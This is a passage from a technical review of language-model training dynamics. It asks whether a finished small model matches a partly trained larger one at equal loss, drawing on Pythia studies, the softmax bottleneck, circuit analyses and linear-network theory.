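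The evidence that induction heads cause the decline in fit to reading times is less clear. Switching off single heads gave mixed results. A training penalty that discouraged the heads from forming reduced the decline, but such a penalty can change other things too. A one-layer model can't form induction heads, yet its fit began to fall at about the same time as a two-layer model's. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the sudden change alters how the model learns afterwards, and that this later learning causes the decline.

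Oh and Schuler also plotted the fit to reading times against perplexity instead of training steps, and models of all sizes fell on roughly one continuous curve. A partly trained 12B model should therefore predict reading times about as well as a fully trained 160M model with the same perplexity. The differences between fully trained models would come mostly from how far each one gets along the curve. But each point on the curve is a single score for a whole set of texts, so two models with the same score could assign low probabilities to different words.

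## Where do a finished small model and an unfinished large one differ?

An unfinished large model can have the same loss as a finished small one, similar test scores and a similar fit to human reading times. These measures are all totals or averages, so the two models could still differ in what they have learned and in how well they learn something new. Such differences would weaken some versions of the claim more than others, since the versions range from equal benchmark scores, through learning in the same order and matching the small model's final state, to sharing an internal mechanism.

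### Equal loss, unequal transfer

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models of different sizes to almost the same loss and tested how useful they were for other tasks. The models learned to fill in a missing token rather than predict the next one, and their training text was artificial. One dataset came from a randomly generated grammar, and another came from a process that moves between hidden states and produces a token from each. The third was text written by Meta's OPT models, using only the 2,000 most common tokens. Because the team knew how each text was generated, they could calculate the true probability of every token and the lowest loss any model could reach.

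Researchers trained each model until its loss stopped falling, then froze its weights. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states to predict a feature of the text, such as which grammatical category occupies a certain place in a sentence. Among models with the same loss, classifiers trained on the larger models' states scored higher by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden-state text and 2.0 on the OPT text.

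Liu and colleagues explain this by flatness. A model is in a flat region if small changes to its weights barely raise its loss. Training on random batches keeps changing the weights slightly even after the loss has stopped falling, and these changes tend to move them towards flatter regions. A large model has more such regions. A small model can be copied into a large one, for example by setting the extra weights to zero, so the large model can use every solution the small one has and many others.

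This argument matters for the endpoint match. Some setting of the large model's weights would probably reproduce the finished small model's outputs exactly, but training may never reach it. In these experiments, training ended with a more useful model.

However, these experiments are weaker evidence against the endpoint match than they appear. At the lowest possible loss, every model gives nearly the true probabilities, so the small and large models have nearly the same outputs. They differ only in their internal states, which is evidence against a shared mechanism. Finished small language models are also very different from the models in these experiments, because their limited size keeps them well above the lowest possible loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to the lowest possible loss on real large-scale text is not yet practical.

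They also found that a model kept getting more useful if training continued after the loss had levelled off. The experiments don't show whether the longer training of a finished small model would help more than the greater size of an unfinished large one.

Models trained on real text can also have nearly the same loss but different abilities. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into corrections to its weights. Their version favours corrections that help with several kinds of text at once. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a loss of 1.602, against 1.606 with the standard optimiser. It scored 59% rather than 44% on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, but 29.6% rather than 32.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With 1-billion-parameter models, the two losses were identical and the gain on GSM8K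 was only two points.

The models in each pair are the same size, so this result doesn't test the effect of size. A supporter of the endpoint match can also reply that a scaling suite normally uses one optimiser throughout. But the result undermines the argument that two models with equal loss must be in nearly the same state. It also means that a checkpoint chosen to match another model's loss may not match its benchmark score, even if some other checkpoint does.

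On GSM8K and a coding test, the better of the two 3-billion-parameter models solved over 95% of the questions that the other one solved. Similarly, the finished 12B Pythia model had memorised most of what the smaller models had. But neither model in Chen's experiment is a stage in the other's training. A better model can therefore have nearly all of a weaker one's abilities without having passed through the weaker one's finished state.

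### Small models that get worse

Von Baer's account predicts that a small model will finish with features that no checkpoint of a large one has. A decline in performance late in training could be such a feature. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured the loss of Pythia models on 50,000 tokens from the Pile. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss reached a minimum and then rose.

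The table compares the best and last checkpoints of the 160M model. In StoryCloze, the model must pick the right ending to a short story. WikiText is a set of Wikipedia articles, and SciQ and ARC-Easy are sets of science questions.

| Test of Pythia 160M | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA accuracy | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 24.6 | 32.9 |
| StoryCloze accuracy | 59.6% | 57.2% |
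| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 30.5 | 33.4 |
| SciQ accuracy | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy accuracy | 46.5% | 43.2% |

The LAMBADA accuracy at the last checkpoint is higher than the 32.8% in the Pythia paper, probably because the teams used different versions of the model or the test. This doesn't affect the comparison within the table.

Godey and colleagues also fitted part of the Chinchilla formula to the larger Pythia models and used it to predict the losses of the smaller ones. The small models' losses were about 8% higher than predicted on average at their last checkpoints, and about 4% higher at their best checkpoints. We would expect the best checkpoints to fall somewhat short because their learning rate was still high. This can't explain the result at the last checkpoints, because the learning rate had finished falling by then.

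Results from other runs are mixed. Van der Wal's team found that accuracy also dropped in small models trained with other random seeds, but Fehlauer's team found that loss kept falling in the runs they studied. The drop in accuracy therefore seems fairly general, while the rise in loss may depend on the run or on the text used to measure it.

### The softmax bottleneck

Godey and colleagues trace the decline to the last step of prediction. Once a model has processed the text so far, it holds the result as a list of numbers called a hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width, which is 512 in Pythia 70M, 768 in the 160M model and 1,024 in the 410M model. The output layer stores another list of the same length for each of about 50,000 tokens. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A function called softmax then turns the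 scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(w(v) · h) / Σ exp(w(u) · h)

Here h is the hidden state, w(v) is the list for token v, and the sum is over every token u in the vocabulary.

Suppose a model has a width of one and a vocabulary of three words. The output layer stores 1 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and −1 for "fish". A hidden state of 2 gives scores of 2, 0 and −2, so "cat" is the most likely word, while a hidden state of −2 makes "fish" the most likely. No hidden state makes "dog" the single most likely word, because its score is always between the other two. Changing the stored numbers would only put a different word in the middle. A model with a width of two could make any of the three words the most likely.

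A real model has the same problem on a larger scale. Its scores form a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every token. The rank of the table is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. A model with a width of 768 can't produce a table with a rank above 768, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. If the correct predictions need a higher rank, the model will get some of them wrong however good its hidden states are.

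Godey and colleagues tested where the limit starts to matter by freezing several models and training new output layers of restricted rank on about 150 million tokens. Predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, whatever the model's size. They also built tables of 5-gram predictions from real text and measured how well a table of lower rank could approximate them. A rank of 1,000 to 2,000 was enough to halve the error, which became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000.

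This is a better explanation of why a narrow model stops improving than of why it gets worse. To explain the decline, Godey and colleagues rely on timing. In the small models, the output layer's weights spread more and more evenly across directions during training, then suddenly concentrate in one. At about the same time, performance drops and the last layer's hidden states start to point in similar directions. The larger models don't collapse this way.

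The evidence for a causal link is only correlational, and the 410M model doesn't fit the explanation very well. Its width is slightly above 1,000 and its last-layer hidden states don't collapse, yet its loss also rises. Something else may contribute to the rise in loss, at least at that size.

If the explanation is right for the 160M model, a large model can't pass through the whole of the 160M model's finished state, because the large model's output layer never collapses. That would weaken the claim of a shared mechanism. It would probably also weaken the endpoint match, since a collapsed output layer should affect which tokens the model gets wrong. The claim of a shared order is mostly unaffected, because the models could still gain skills in the same order before the small one declined.

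The best defence of the endpoint match is to compare the large model with the small model's best checkpoint instead of its last. Pythia 160M's decline could be the result of unusually long training, since it trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter and Hoffmann's team had recommended about 20 for the best use of compute. This defence is reasonable, but it changes the claim, because the large model would then pass through the small one's peak rather than its finished state.

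The decline also allows a useful test. If a 160M model's loss falls and then rises, some earlier checkpoint has the same loss as the last one. A researcher could find a 1.4B checkpoint with that loss too, and measure its KL divergence from both 160M checkpoints. If it is closer to the earlier one, that would favour von Baer's account, while if it is closer to the last one, that would be good evidence for the endpoint match. Equal loss couldn't explain either result, because all three checkpoints have the same loss. The two unfinished models would first need some extra training with a falling learning rate.

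### Skills that small models lose

Pythia 70M, the smallest model in the original suite, also partly loses induction. Howe measured this with a prefix-matching score. When a token appears for a second time, the score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token that followed its first appearance. The best head's score was 0.93 after 2.1 billion tokens but only 0.36 after 67 billion, less than a quarter of the way through training.

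Howe tested Pythia models up to 410M parameters and reports the loss of induction only for the 70M model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) provides the nearest evidence on larger models. It followed four simple skills in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that models generally kept these skills once they had learned them. The only marked decline was again in the 70M model, which got worse at matching verbs to their subjects towards the end of training.

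Neither study shows a large model losing induction, but the endpoint match doesn't require that. The large model only has to be in the small model's state at one moment, which could happen while its induction heads are half-formed. The timing is roughly right. With either the published or the refitted constants, the Chinchilla formula predicts that the 12B model reaches the finished 70M model's loss after about 2 billion tokens, close to when induction heads form in the smaller Pythia models. A real 12B run would probably take longer to reach that loss, and by then its induction heads may be complete.

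Even if the two models' scores matched, it would be surprising if the models matched in other ways, because the 12B model would have trained on about 2 billion tokens and the 70M model on 300 billion. The loss of induction is therefore some evidence against a shared mechanism and weaker evidence against the endpoint match. It also complicates the idea that models learn skills in the same order, because skills that are learned and then lost don't have a simple order. But this evidence comes from one small model, and the fall in the best head's score might partly mean that induction is now spread across several heads.

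*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) reports a similar decline at a larger size. Billa tested Pythia models on logical deduction puzzles, which require working out the order of several objects from clues. The 410M model reached 28% at step 100,000 and then fell to 4%. The 2.8B model scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end.

The 2.8B model must have scored 4% at some point as it improved, so the weakest version of the claim holds. But at that point the 2.8B model was just beginning to solve the puzzles, while the finished 410M model had been able to solve more of them earlier in training. If the finished 410M model retains any trace of that earlier ability, for example in the probabilities it gives to correct answers, a 2.8B model that has never had the ability may not reproduce that trace.

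This is only one task, and low scores on it may partly reflect answers in the wrong form. The scores start at 0%, although a model that guessed among a few listed answers would get some right. The 410M model may therefore have changed how it answers rather than lost the ability to reason.

### Learning something new after long training

Two models with the same outputs could still respond differently to further training. Developers usually follow pretraining with fine-tuning, a shorter phase on more specific data, such as examples of how to follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. Without fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after fine-tuning on instructions, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did 2 to 3%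 worse on several tests than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens.

OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. This could mean that larger models can take more pretraining before they become harder to fine-tune. The 1B model had trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter and the 7B model on about 430, so the 7B model might decline in a longer run.

Comparing OLMo checkpoints is difficult because the later ones also have a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, ending each run with a learning rate of zero. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights, the models trained for longer lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

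Their explanation uses a simplified network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Each new feature improves the network's predictions, but it also adds something that noise can disrupt. Suppose the network has d inputs and d outputs, and the noise has standard deviation γ. After noise, learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss by at least

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

With d = 50 and γ = 0.1, 2dγ² is 1. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 then lowers the loss by 0.25 without noise but increases the damage from noise by 0.5, so the noisy network's loss rises by 0.25. Learning strong features still lowers the noisy network's loss, but beyond some point the remaining features are so weak that further pretraining raises it.

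This seems to conflict with Liu's finding that longer training made models flatter and more useful. Springer and colleagues reply that Liu's models had trained until their loss stopped falling, which rarely happens with web text. The tests also differ, because Liu's main results came from models with frozen weights, while fine-tuning changes them.

The result suggests that a finished small model in a scaling suite may be more fragile than a large model with the same loss. The finished 410M Pythia model has trained on over 700 tokens per parameter, while the 12B model reaches the same loss after about one token per parameter. If a developer fine-tuned both on the same examples, the small model might forget more of what it had learned. This remains a prediction, because Springer's team didn't compare models of different sizes at equal loss, and the large model's higher learning rate at that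 point could also affect how it responds to fine-tuning.

If it is correct, it would weaken the claim of a shared mechanism, but all three versions of the claim that concern outputs could still be true, because they describe what a model does before anyone changes it. The difference could matter more to a developer than any small gap in predictions, since few people use a model exactly as it comes out of pretraining.

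### How soon the layers settle

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, studied how the layers of Pythia models change during training. They ran the same text through each checkpoint, recorded each layer's output, and compared it with the output of the same layer at the end of training. Their similarity measure is 1 when both outputs arrange the inputs in the same pattern and 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

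By 20% of the way through training, the 2.8B model's layers had an average similarity to their final state of 0.8 for their feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, and 0.7 for their attention parts. In the 70M and 160M models, the average similarity was about 0.5. Early layers settled first at every size, but many later layers in the small models reached their final state only near the end of training.

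This is a problem for the idea that a small model is a large one that stopped developing early. If that were true, the small model should change little in the rest of its run, but its layers keep changing for most of it. The learning rate may explain some of this, since Pythia 160M's peak rate is nearly four times the 2.8B model's, and larger updates could keep its layers changing. Another possible reason is that the small models' weights use a shrinking share of their available dimensions as training goes on. Layers that use more of their dimensions tend to settle sooner, though Diehl Martinez and colleagues, who suggest this explanation, note that it rests only on a correlation.

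An endpoint match is still possible even though the large model settles early. The Chinchilla formula predicts that the 2.8B model reaches the finished 160M model's loss about 2 to 3% of the way through training, when its layers are still changing quickly. It could match the small model's outputs at that point and then keep changing. The result is therefore only weak evidence against any of the four versions, although it counts against truncated development as the explanation for them.

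Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared each model only with its own final state. The similarity measure they used works for layers of different widths, so a researcher could also compare the finished 160M model's layers with those of each 2.8B checkpoint. If some 2.8B checkpoint were about as similar to the finished 160M model as another 160M training run is, that would be much better evidence for a shared mechanism than anything available now.

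### The same method with different parts

Tigges and colleagues compared mechanisms across model sizes by looking for circuits, the smallest sets of attention heads and feed-forward layers that account for a model's behaviour on a task. They estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the right answer, then kept just enough of the most important ones to reproduce at least 80% of the model's performance. They checked each circuit by replacing the signals on all the other connections with signals from a misleading input. If the model still gave its usual answer, the circuit accounted for most of its behaviour on the task.

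The most detailed example is a task with two names. After "When Priya and Tom got to the park, Tom threw the ball to", the model should predict "Priya". In Pythia 160M, one group of attention heads detects that "Tom" has appeared twice. A second group uses this to steer attention away from "Tom", and a third copies the remaining name. Other heads lower the probability of the repeated name directly.

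The team then measured how much performance depended on each step in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same steps were important at every size and stayed important for the rest of training. This supports the claim that the models share a mechanism, at least if we describe the mechanism as a series of steps.

The parts that carry out the steps are less similar. Larger models tended to have circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. The larger models' circuits had a type of head that detects repeated tokens, which the 160M model's circuit lacked. The two smallest models' circuits changed more abruptly during training, and sometimes one head took over another's function. In the 160M model, one head started copying names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, but the model could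 still do the task.

A supporter of the claim can reasonably say that swapping parts doesn't matter if the method is the same, since two models with different numbers of heads can't fairly be expected to use exactly the same ones. But then the shared method isn't evidence that the large model passes through the small one's finished state in particular, because the large model also has that method at every later checkpoint, including its last.

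The choice of tasks also favours similarity. The team chose simple tasks that almost all the models learn to do about equally well, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. The strongest evidence against a shared mechanism would probably come from tasks that a small model does badly, because its limited size might lead it to use a cruder method. These results can't show whether small models do this.

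### The shape of the hidden states

Billa compared the hidden states of Pythia 160M, 410M and 2.8B with a measure called RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions the states really use. If the states vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, RankMe is 2. He calculated RankMe separately for seven sets of text, including arithmetic problems, factual questions and passages from the Pile.

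For every set and every model size, RankMe fell by 50 to 90% from the start of training to a low between steps 32 and 256, then partly recovered. Billa also ranked the seven sets by how many dimensions they used. The ranking was the same in the 160M and 410M models. In the 2.8B model, one neighbouring pair swapped places, giving a rank correlation of 0.964. The correlation between the 160M and 2.8B models was above 0.92 at 71 of the 72 checkpoints he compared.

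These results fit the idea that models of different sizes develop in similar ways, but the high correlations are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The comparison starts with untrained models, and only one checkpoint has a correlation below 0.92, so the rankings must agree almost from the first step, before the models have learned much. The agreement therefore probably comes partly from the texts. The sets also range from 16 to 200 examples. If Billa recorded one hidden state per example, the hidden states for the smallest set could span at most 16 dimensions, whatever the model had learned.

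He compared the models at the same training step rather than at the same loss, so his results don't test whether a finished small model matches an unfinished large one with the same loss. RankMe also counts dimensions without showing what they represent. A finished 160M model and an unfinished 2.8B model could use the same number of dimensions for arithmetic problems and still give different answers.

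## Why might size and training time have similar effects?

Suppose that all models learn things in the same order. A small model would run out of capacity at some point in that order, and a large model would reach the same point partway through training, so the large model would at that stage match the finished small one.

Something close to this provably happens in one very simple kind of network when the items on the list differ enough in importance. For language models, it is only a hypothesis.

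### A network with an exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with two layers of weights. The first layer computes each hidden unit's value as a weighted sum of the inputs, and the second computes each output as a weighted sum of those values, so the network is linear. Its width is its number of hidden units.

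The singular value decomposition splits the links between inputs and outputs in the training data into separate patterns. Each pattern ties a group of inputs to a group of outputs, and patterns that explain more of the data have a larger strength, s. The network's own strength for each pattern, u, starts near zero and should grow to s.

In the simplest case, u is the product of a weight a in the first layer and a weight b in the second. Training changes both weights to reduce the squared error (s − ab)². If we choose the unit of time to absorb the learning rate, this gives

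da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and their product follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first, because the correction to each weight is proportional to the other weight, which is still tiny. It then speeds up, and slows again as u approaches s. For a starting value of u0, the solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u0)

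The strength s appears in the exponent, so strong patterns grow much faster than weak ones. With u0 = 0.001, patterns with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reach 1.71, 0.05 and 0.01 by t = 1.

A network of width k can hold only k patterns. Training could stop with any k of them, but Saxe and colleagues note that only the set of the k strongest is stable. With any other set, a trace of a stronger missing pattern grows until it replaces a weaker one. A fully trained narrow network therefore has the k strongest patterns, which are also the ones a wide network learns first.

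### A fair match and a poor one

We can now run a matched-loss comparison without training anything. The dataset has three patterns, and we compare a finished network of width 2 with a wide network that has room for all three. The loss is the sum of the squared gaps between the strengths in the data and those in the network. The table compares the two networks for two sets of strengths, again with u0 = 0.001. It also shows when the wide network comes closest to the finished narrow one, regardless of the wide network's loss at that point.

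| | Strengths 4, 2 and 1 | Strengths 4, 2 and 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished width-2 network | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 0) |
| Its loss | 1.00 | 3.61 |
| Wide network at the same loss | (4.00, 1.60, 0.08) at t = 2.25 | (3.99, 0.68, 0.53) at t = 1.74 |
| Squared distance between them | 0.16 | 2.01 |
| Wide network at its closest | (4.00, 1.89, 0.16) at t = 2.62 | (4.00, 1.14, 0.92) at t = 1.97 |
| Squared distance between them | 0.04 | 1.59 |

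With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the match is fair because the wide network has learned most of the second pattern and hardly any of the third. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1.9, it learns the last two patterns almost together, so no checkpoint has one without the other.

Whether two patterns are learned separately depends on the time between them. A pattern of strength s is half learned at about t = ln(s/u0)/(2s), which is 1.90 for a strength of 2, 1.99 for a strength of 1.9 and 3.45 for a strength of 1. A pattern of strength 2 takes about 1.1 units of time to go from 10% to 90% learned, so the gap of 1.55 between strengths 2 and 1 is long enough to separate them, but the gap of 0.09 between strengths 2 and 1.9 is too short. Smaller starting weights lengthen the gaps, but u0 would have to be roughly 10^−36 to separate strengths of 2 and 1.9 properly.

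So the endpoint match requires the patterns to have well-separated strengths, especially a clear gap between the weakest pattern the small network keeps and the strongest one it leaves out.

Close strengths also make it harder to tell when the narrow network is finished. When patterns with strengths of 2 and 1.9 compete for the narrow network's second place, the equations imply that the ratio of their weights changes only as e^(0.1t). The wide network has learned nearly all of both patterns by t = 3, but in the narrow network, if the two weights start out equal, the stronger pattern's weight takes about 46 units of time to become 100 times the other's. If training stops before then, the narrow network ends up with a mixture of the two patterns.

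The match in the first example depends on the second layer of weights, not just on equal loss, because the second layer lets strong patterns speed up before weak ones have begun to grow. In a network with only one layer, each pattern grows from zero as s(1 − e^(−t)), so all patterns are the same fraction complete at any moment. When the loss of this network is 1.00, its pattern strengths are (3.13, 1.56, 0.78). Its squared distance from the finished narrow network is then 1.56, almost ten times that of the wide two-layer network.

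Real image classifiers also learn unevenly. Mao and colleagues compared the paths their networks took during training with the shortest path from equal probabilities for every label to the correct labels. A network on the shortest path would learn every picture at the same rate. None of the networks followed it, perhaps because they learned easy pictures early and confusing ones late.

The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs, small starting weights and very small training steps. In one of Saxe and colleagues' simulations, a nonlinear network followed nearly the same curves, but they warn that the similarity probably depends on the problem. A linear network can't represent most of what a language model learns, so the result shows only that an endpoint match is possible and helps identify what could prevent one.

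### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli later used the same solution to explain why children usually learn broad categories before narrow ones (*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, 2018). They generated data by passing features down an imaginary evolutionary tree, with a small chance that each feature would change on each branch. In such data, the distinctions near the root of the tree are strongest, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish.

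We can work through a small version of their example. Suppose a network learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. The canary also flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. There are four patterns in this data:

- what all four have in common, with a strength of √7, or 2.65
- animals against plants, with a strength of √3, or 1.73
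- the canary against the salmon, with a strength of 1
- the oak against the rose, with a strength of 1

A network of width 2 finishes training with only the two broadest patterns. It correctly predicts which items grow, move and have roots, but it gives the same outputs for the canary and the salmon, so each scores 0.5 for flying, where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

A wide network makes a milder version of the same mistake for a while. With u0 = 0.001, its score for a flying salmon rises to about 0.38, then falls back to zero as it learns to separate the two animals. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to young children's false beliefs, such as thinking that worms have bones. The error also resembles the temporary setbacks that Xia's team found on some tokens in the larger OPT models. The linear network shows one way such setbacks could happen, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism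 causes them in OPT.

General features come before special ones here, as in von Baer's first rule. But the wide network also passes close to the narrow one's finished state, while his third and fourth rules say an embryo never comes close to another animal's adult form. These can both be true as long as the smaller network develops no special features of its own. The narrow network learns the broad patterns and stops, unlike a fish, which develops its own special features as it becomes an adult.

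The narrow network also learns its patterns at the same pace as the wide one, as truncated development predicts. In the example with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, a narrow network with the same starting values has reached (4.00, 1.60, 0) at t = 2.25. The wide network is then much closer to this unfinished narrow network than to the finished one, with squared distances of 0.007 and 0.16.

### Skills in order of use

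*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to extend this idea to language models. Its quantization hypothesis suggests that what a model learns comes in indivisible units, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a rule of grammar or a method for continuing a sequence of numbers. Under this hypothesis, a model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first.

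They also assume that the chance a model needs the k-th quantum for a given prediction follows a power law, proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If learning any quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on each prediction that needs it, a model that has learned the first n quanta has an excess loss proportional to n^−α. This would explain why loss falls smoothly with scale even though models learn in jumps.

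Size and training time then both limit n. If every quantum needs C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for about N/C quanta. If the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often the model uses it, and the first quantum takes T steps, a model has learned (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta after S steps.

Let α be 1 and T be 10 steps, so that a model learns the n-th quantum at step 10n². A small model with room for 100 quanta fills up at step 100,000 and stops changing. A large model with room for 1,000 has learned the same 100 quanta by then, so the two models have exactly the same skills. The large model keeps learning until step 10 million.

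*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same reasoning to limited text. Repeating a text doesn't add new rare skills, so the amount of distinct text also limits n, and the loss depends on size and data only through n. If that is right, models with equal loss have the same skills.

In Michaud's version, though, the two models match at the same training step, as in truncated development. Real large models learn faster than that. The Chinchilla formula predicts that a 12B model reaches the finished 410M model's loss about 5% of the way through a Pythia run, and the small Pythia models keep changing long after that point. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently and that their model leaves this out. A match is still possible, because a large model could work down the same list faster and reach the small model's position earlier.

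The quantization model and the Domino model disagree about how quickly models learn, but this matters little here because the endpoint match depends on what models learn first. In the quantization model, if loss falls with size as N^(−α), it falls with training steps as S^(−α/(α+1)). With the published Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 for size, this gives 0.25 for steps, compared with a published 0.28 for data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates the effect of training steps. It proposes the Domino model, which predicts equal exponents for size and steps and seems to fit published results better.

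### What the list has to be like

For a finished small model to match a larger one partway through training, the skills on the list must be more than roughly ordered. Models must learn each skill completely or not at all, small and large models must rank the skills in the same way, and a small model must use its limited capacity for the skills at the top.

Michaud and colleagues showed that a network can approximately meet these conditions on an artificial task. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones had an odd or even sum. Wider networks and networks trained for longer solved more puzzles, roughly from the most common to the least. They usually went quite suddenly from failing a puzzle to solving it.

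Results were noisier when the team varied width than when they varied the amount of data. The team suggests that a network's random starting weights partly determine which puzzles it learns. If so, a finished small network would lack some puzzles near the top of the list and have others from further down, which would be a problem for the endpoint match. The smallest Pythia models also differ considerably in their predictions at the end of training when they are trained with different seeds.

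The pattern is less clear in language than in the puzzles. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens drops sharply at one model size, as it should if the prediction depends on a single skill, but on most tokens it improves at several sizes. This could mean that most predictions use many skills, though the researchers accept that learning may instead be gradual. They say the existence of discrete skills is probably their riskiest assumption.

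This matters because neighbouring skills in a power law are almost equally useful. The Pythia losses imply that the use of the k-th skill falls off roughly as k^−1.083, so the hundredth skill would be only about 1% more useful than the next. In the linear network, patterns that close in strength grow together, as in the example with strengths of 2 and 1.9. An unfinished large model could then have a wide band of half-learned skills where the small model has a sharp cutoff. The two models would still match on the most common skills but differ on those near the small model's limit, which are the most informative for testing the endpoint match.

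There is also little direct evidence that real skills follow such a power law. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by which of the model's weights mattered for each prediction. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing numbered lists. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. The difference is within the method's uncertainty, but that uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this isn't a very strict test of the theory.

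Skills probably also differ in how much room they need. Suppose a small model has 10 units of free room. It could learn skill A, which takes all 10 units and would be used in 5% of predictions, or skills B and C, which take 5 units each and would each be used in 3%. B and C are the better use of the room. But if training time depends only on how often a model uses a skill, a large model learns A first, so it never has B and C without A. The quantization model avoids this problem by assuming that every skill takes the same amount of room.

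It also assumes that skills are independent, which seems wrong for at least some of them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) offers evidence that related skills develop together. It extracts a summary of a model's internal state on each task, then predicts the learning curve of a held-out task from the curves of tasks with similar summaries. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variance, depending on the model. A model might therefore learn a rare skill early because it resembles a common one. This wouldn't harm the endpoint match if it happened in the same way at every size, but frequency would explain less of the order in which models learn skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several rival explanations, including some in which a model has to learn one skill before another.

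The idea that a small model simply lacks the skills further down the list is also open to doubt. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap (superposition), but overlapping features interfere with one another. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studied this in a toy model. In that model, a narrow network with little overlap represents only the most frequent features and its loss comes from the missing ones, while a network with a lot of overlap represents all the features and its loss comes from interference.

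In the second case, loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that the same researchers fitted an exponent of 0.91 to openly available language models, close to the 1 that this relationship predicts. If language models do work this way, a finished small model has a blurred version of nearly every feature, while an unfinished large one may have clear versions of common features and almost nothing of rare ones. The two models could have the same loss but make quite different mistakes. This is a reason to doubt that larger models pass through the finished states of smaller ones, but it doesn't refute the idea, because the review cautions that the fit doesn't identify what causes the loss throughout the network.

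An experiment could test whether larger size and longer training add skills in the same order, from most to least used. Researchers could make one skill ten times as common in the training text, then train models of several sizes on the original and altered versions. They would record the smallest model that ever learns the skill and the step at which the largest model learns it. If how often a skill is used determines both, smaller models should become able to learn the skill, and the largest model should learn it earlier. If only the timing changes, size and training time must limit different things.

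### From simple statistics to complex ones

Another possible ranking is by complexity. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers first use simple statistics, such as the average value of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later use more complicated relationships.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by editing pictures. For example, they might change the colours of an aeroplane picture so that its simple statistics matched those of bird pictures, though a person would still see an aeroplane. Early in training, networks often classified the edited pictures by their new statistics. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network put over 40% of them in the new category, compared with the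 10% expected from guessing among ten categories. This tendency weakened later in training.

Belrose and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect networks to learn simple statistics before complex ones. They write the loss as a sum of terms, each a statistic of the data multiplied by the network's sensitivity to it. In an untrained network, the terms for complex statistics should be very small, so learning the simple ones should reduce the loss more. They describe this as an intuition and don't prove it for trained networks. They do prove that, for text, these statistics are equivalent to n-gram frequencies, which connects the theory to the n-gram phases in language models.

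Model size had "a remarkably small effect" on the learning curves of the image classifiers. This is good evidence that small and large networks learn in the same order and at similar times, but it gives little support to the idea that large networks pass through the finished states of small ones. That would require small networks to stop at simple statistics, and in these experiments they went on to learn complex ones too.

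The team also tested Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters on text generated from 1-gram and 2-gram frequencies. Loss on this text fell until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. It probably rose because the models began to use context that is meaningless in such text. It probably fell again because they learned to use the earlier part of a passage to recognise what kind of text it is. The 12B model's predictions improved over the course of a 2-gram passage only after step 8,000.

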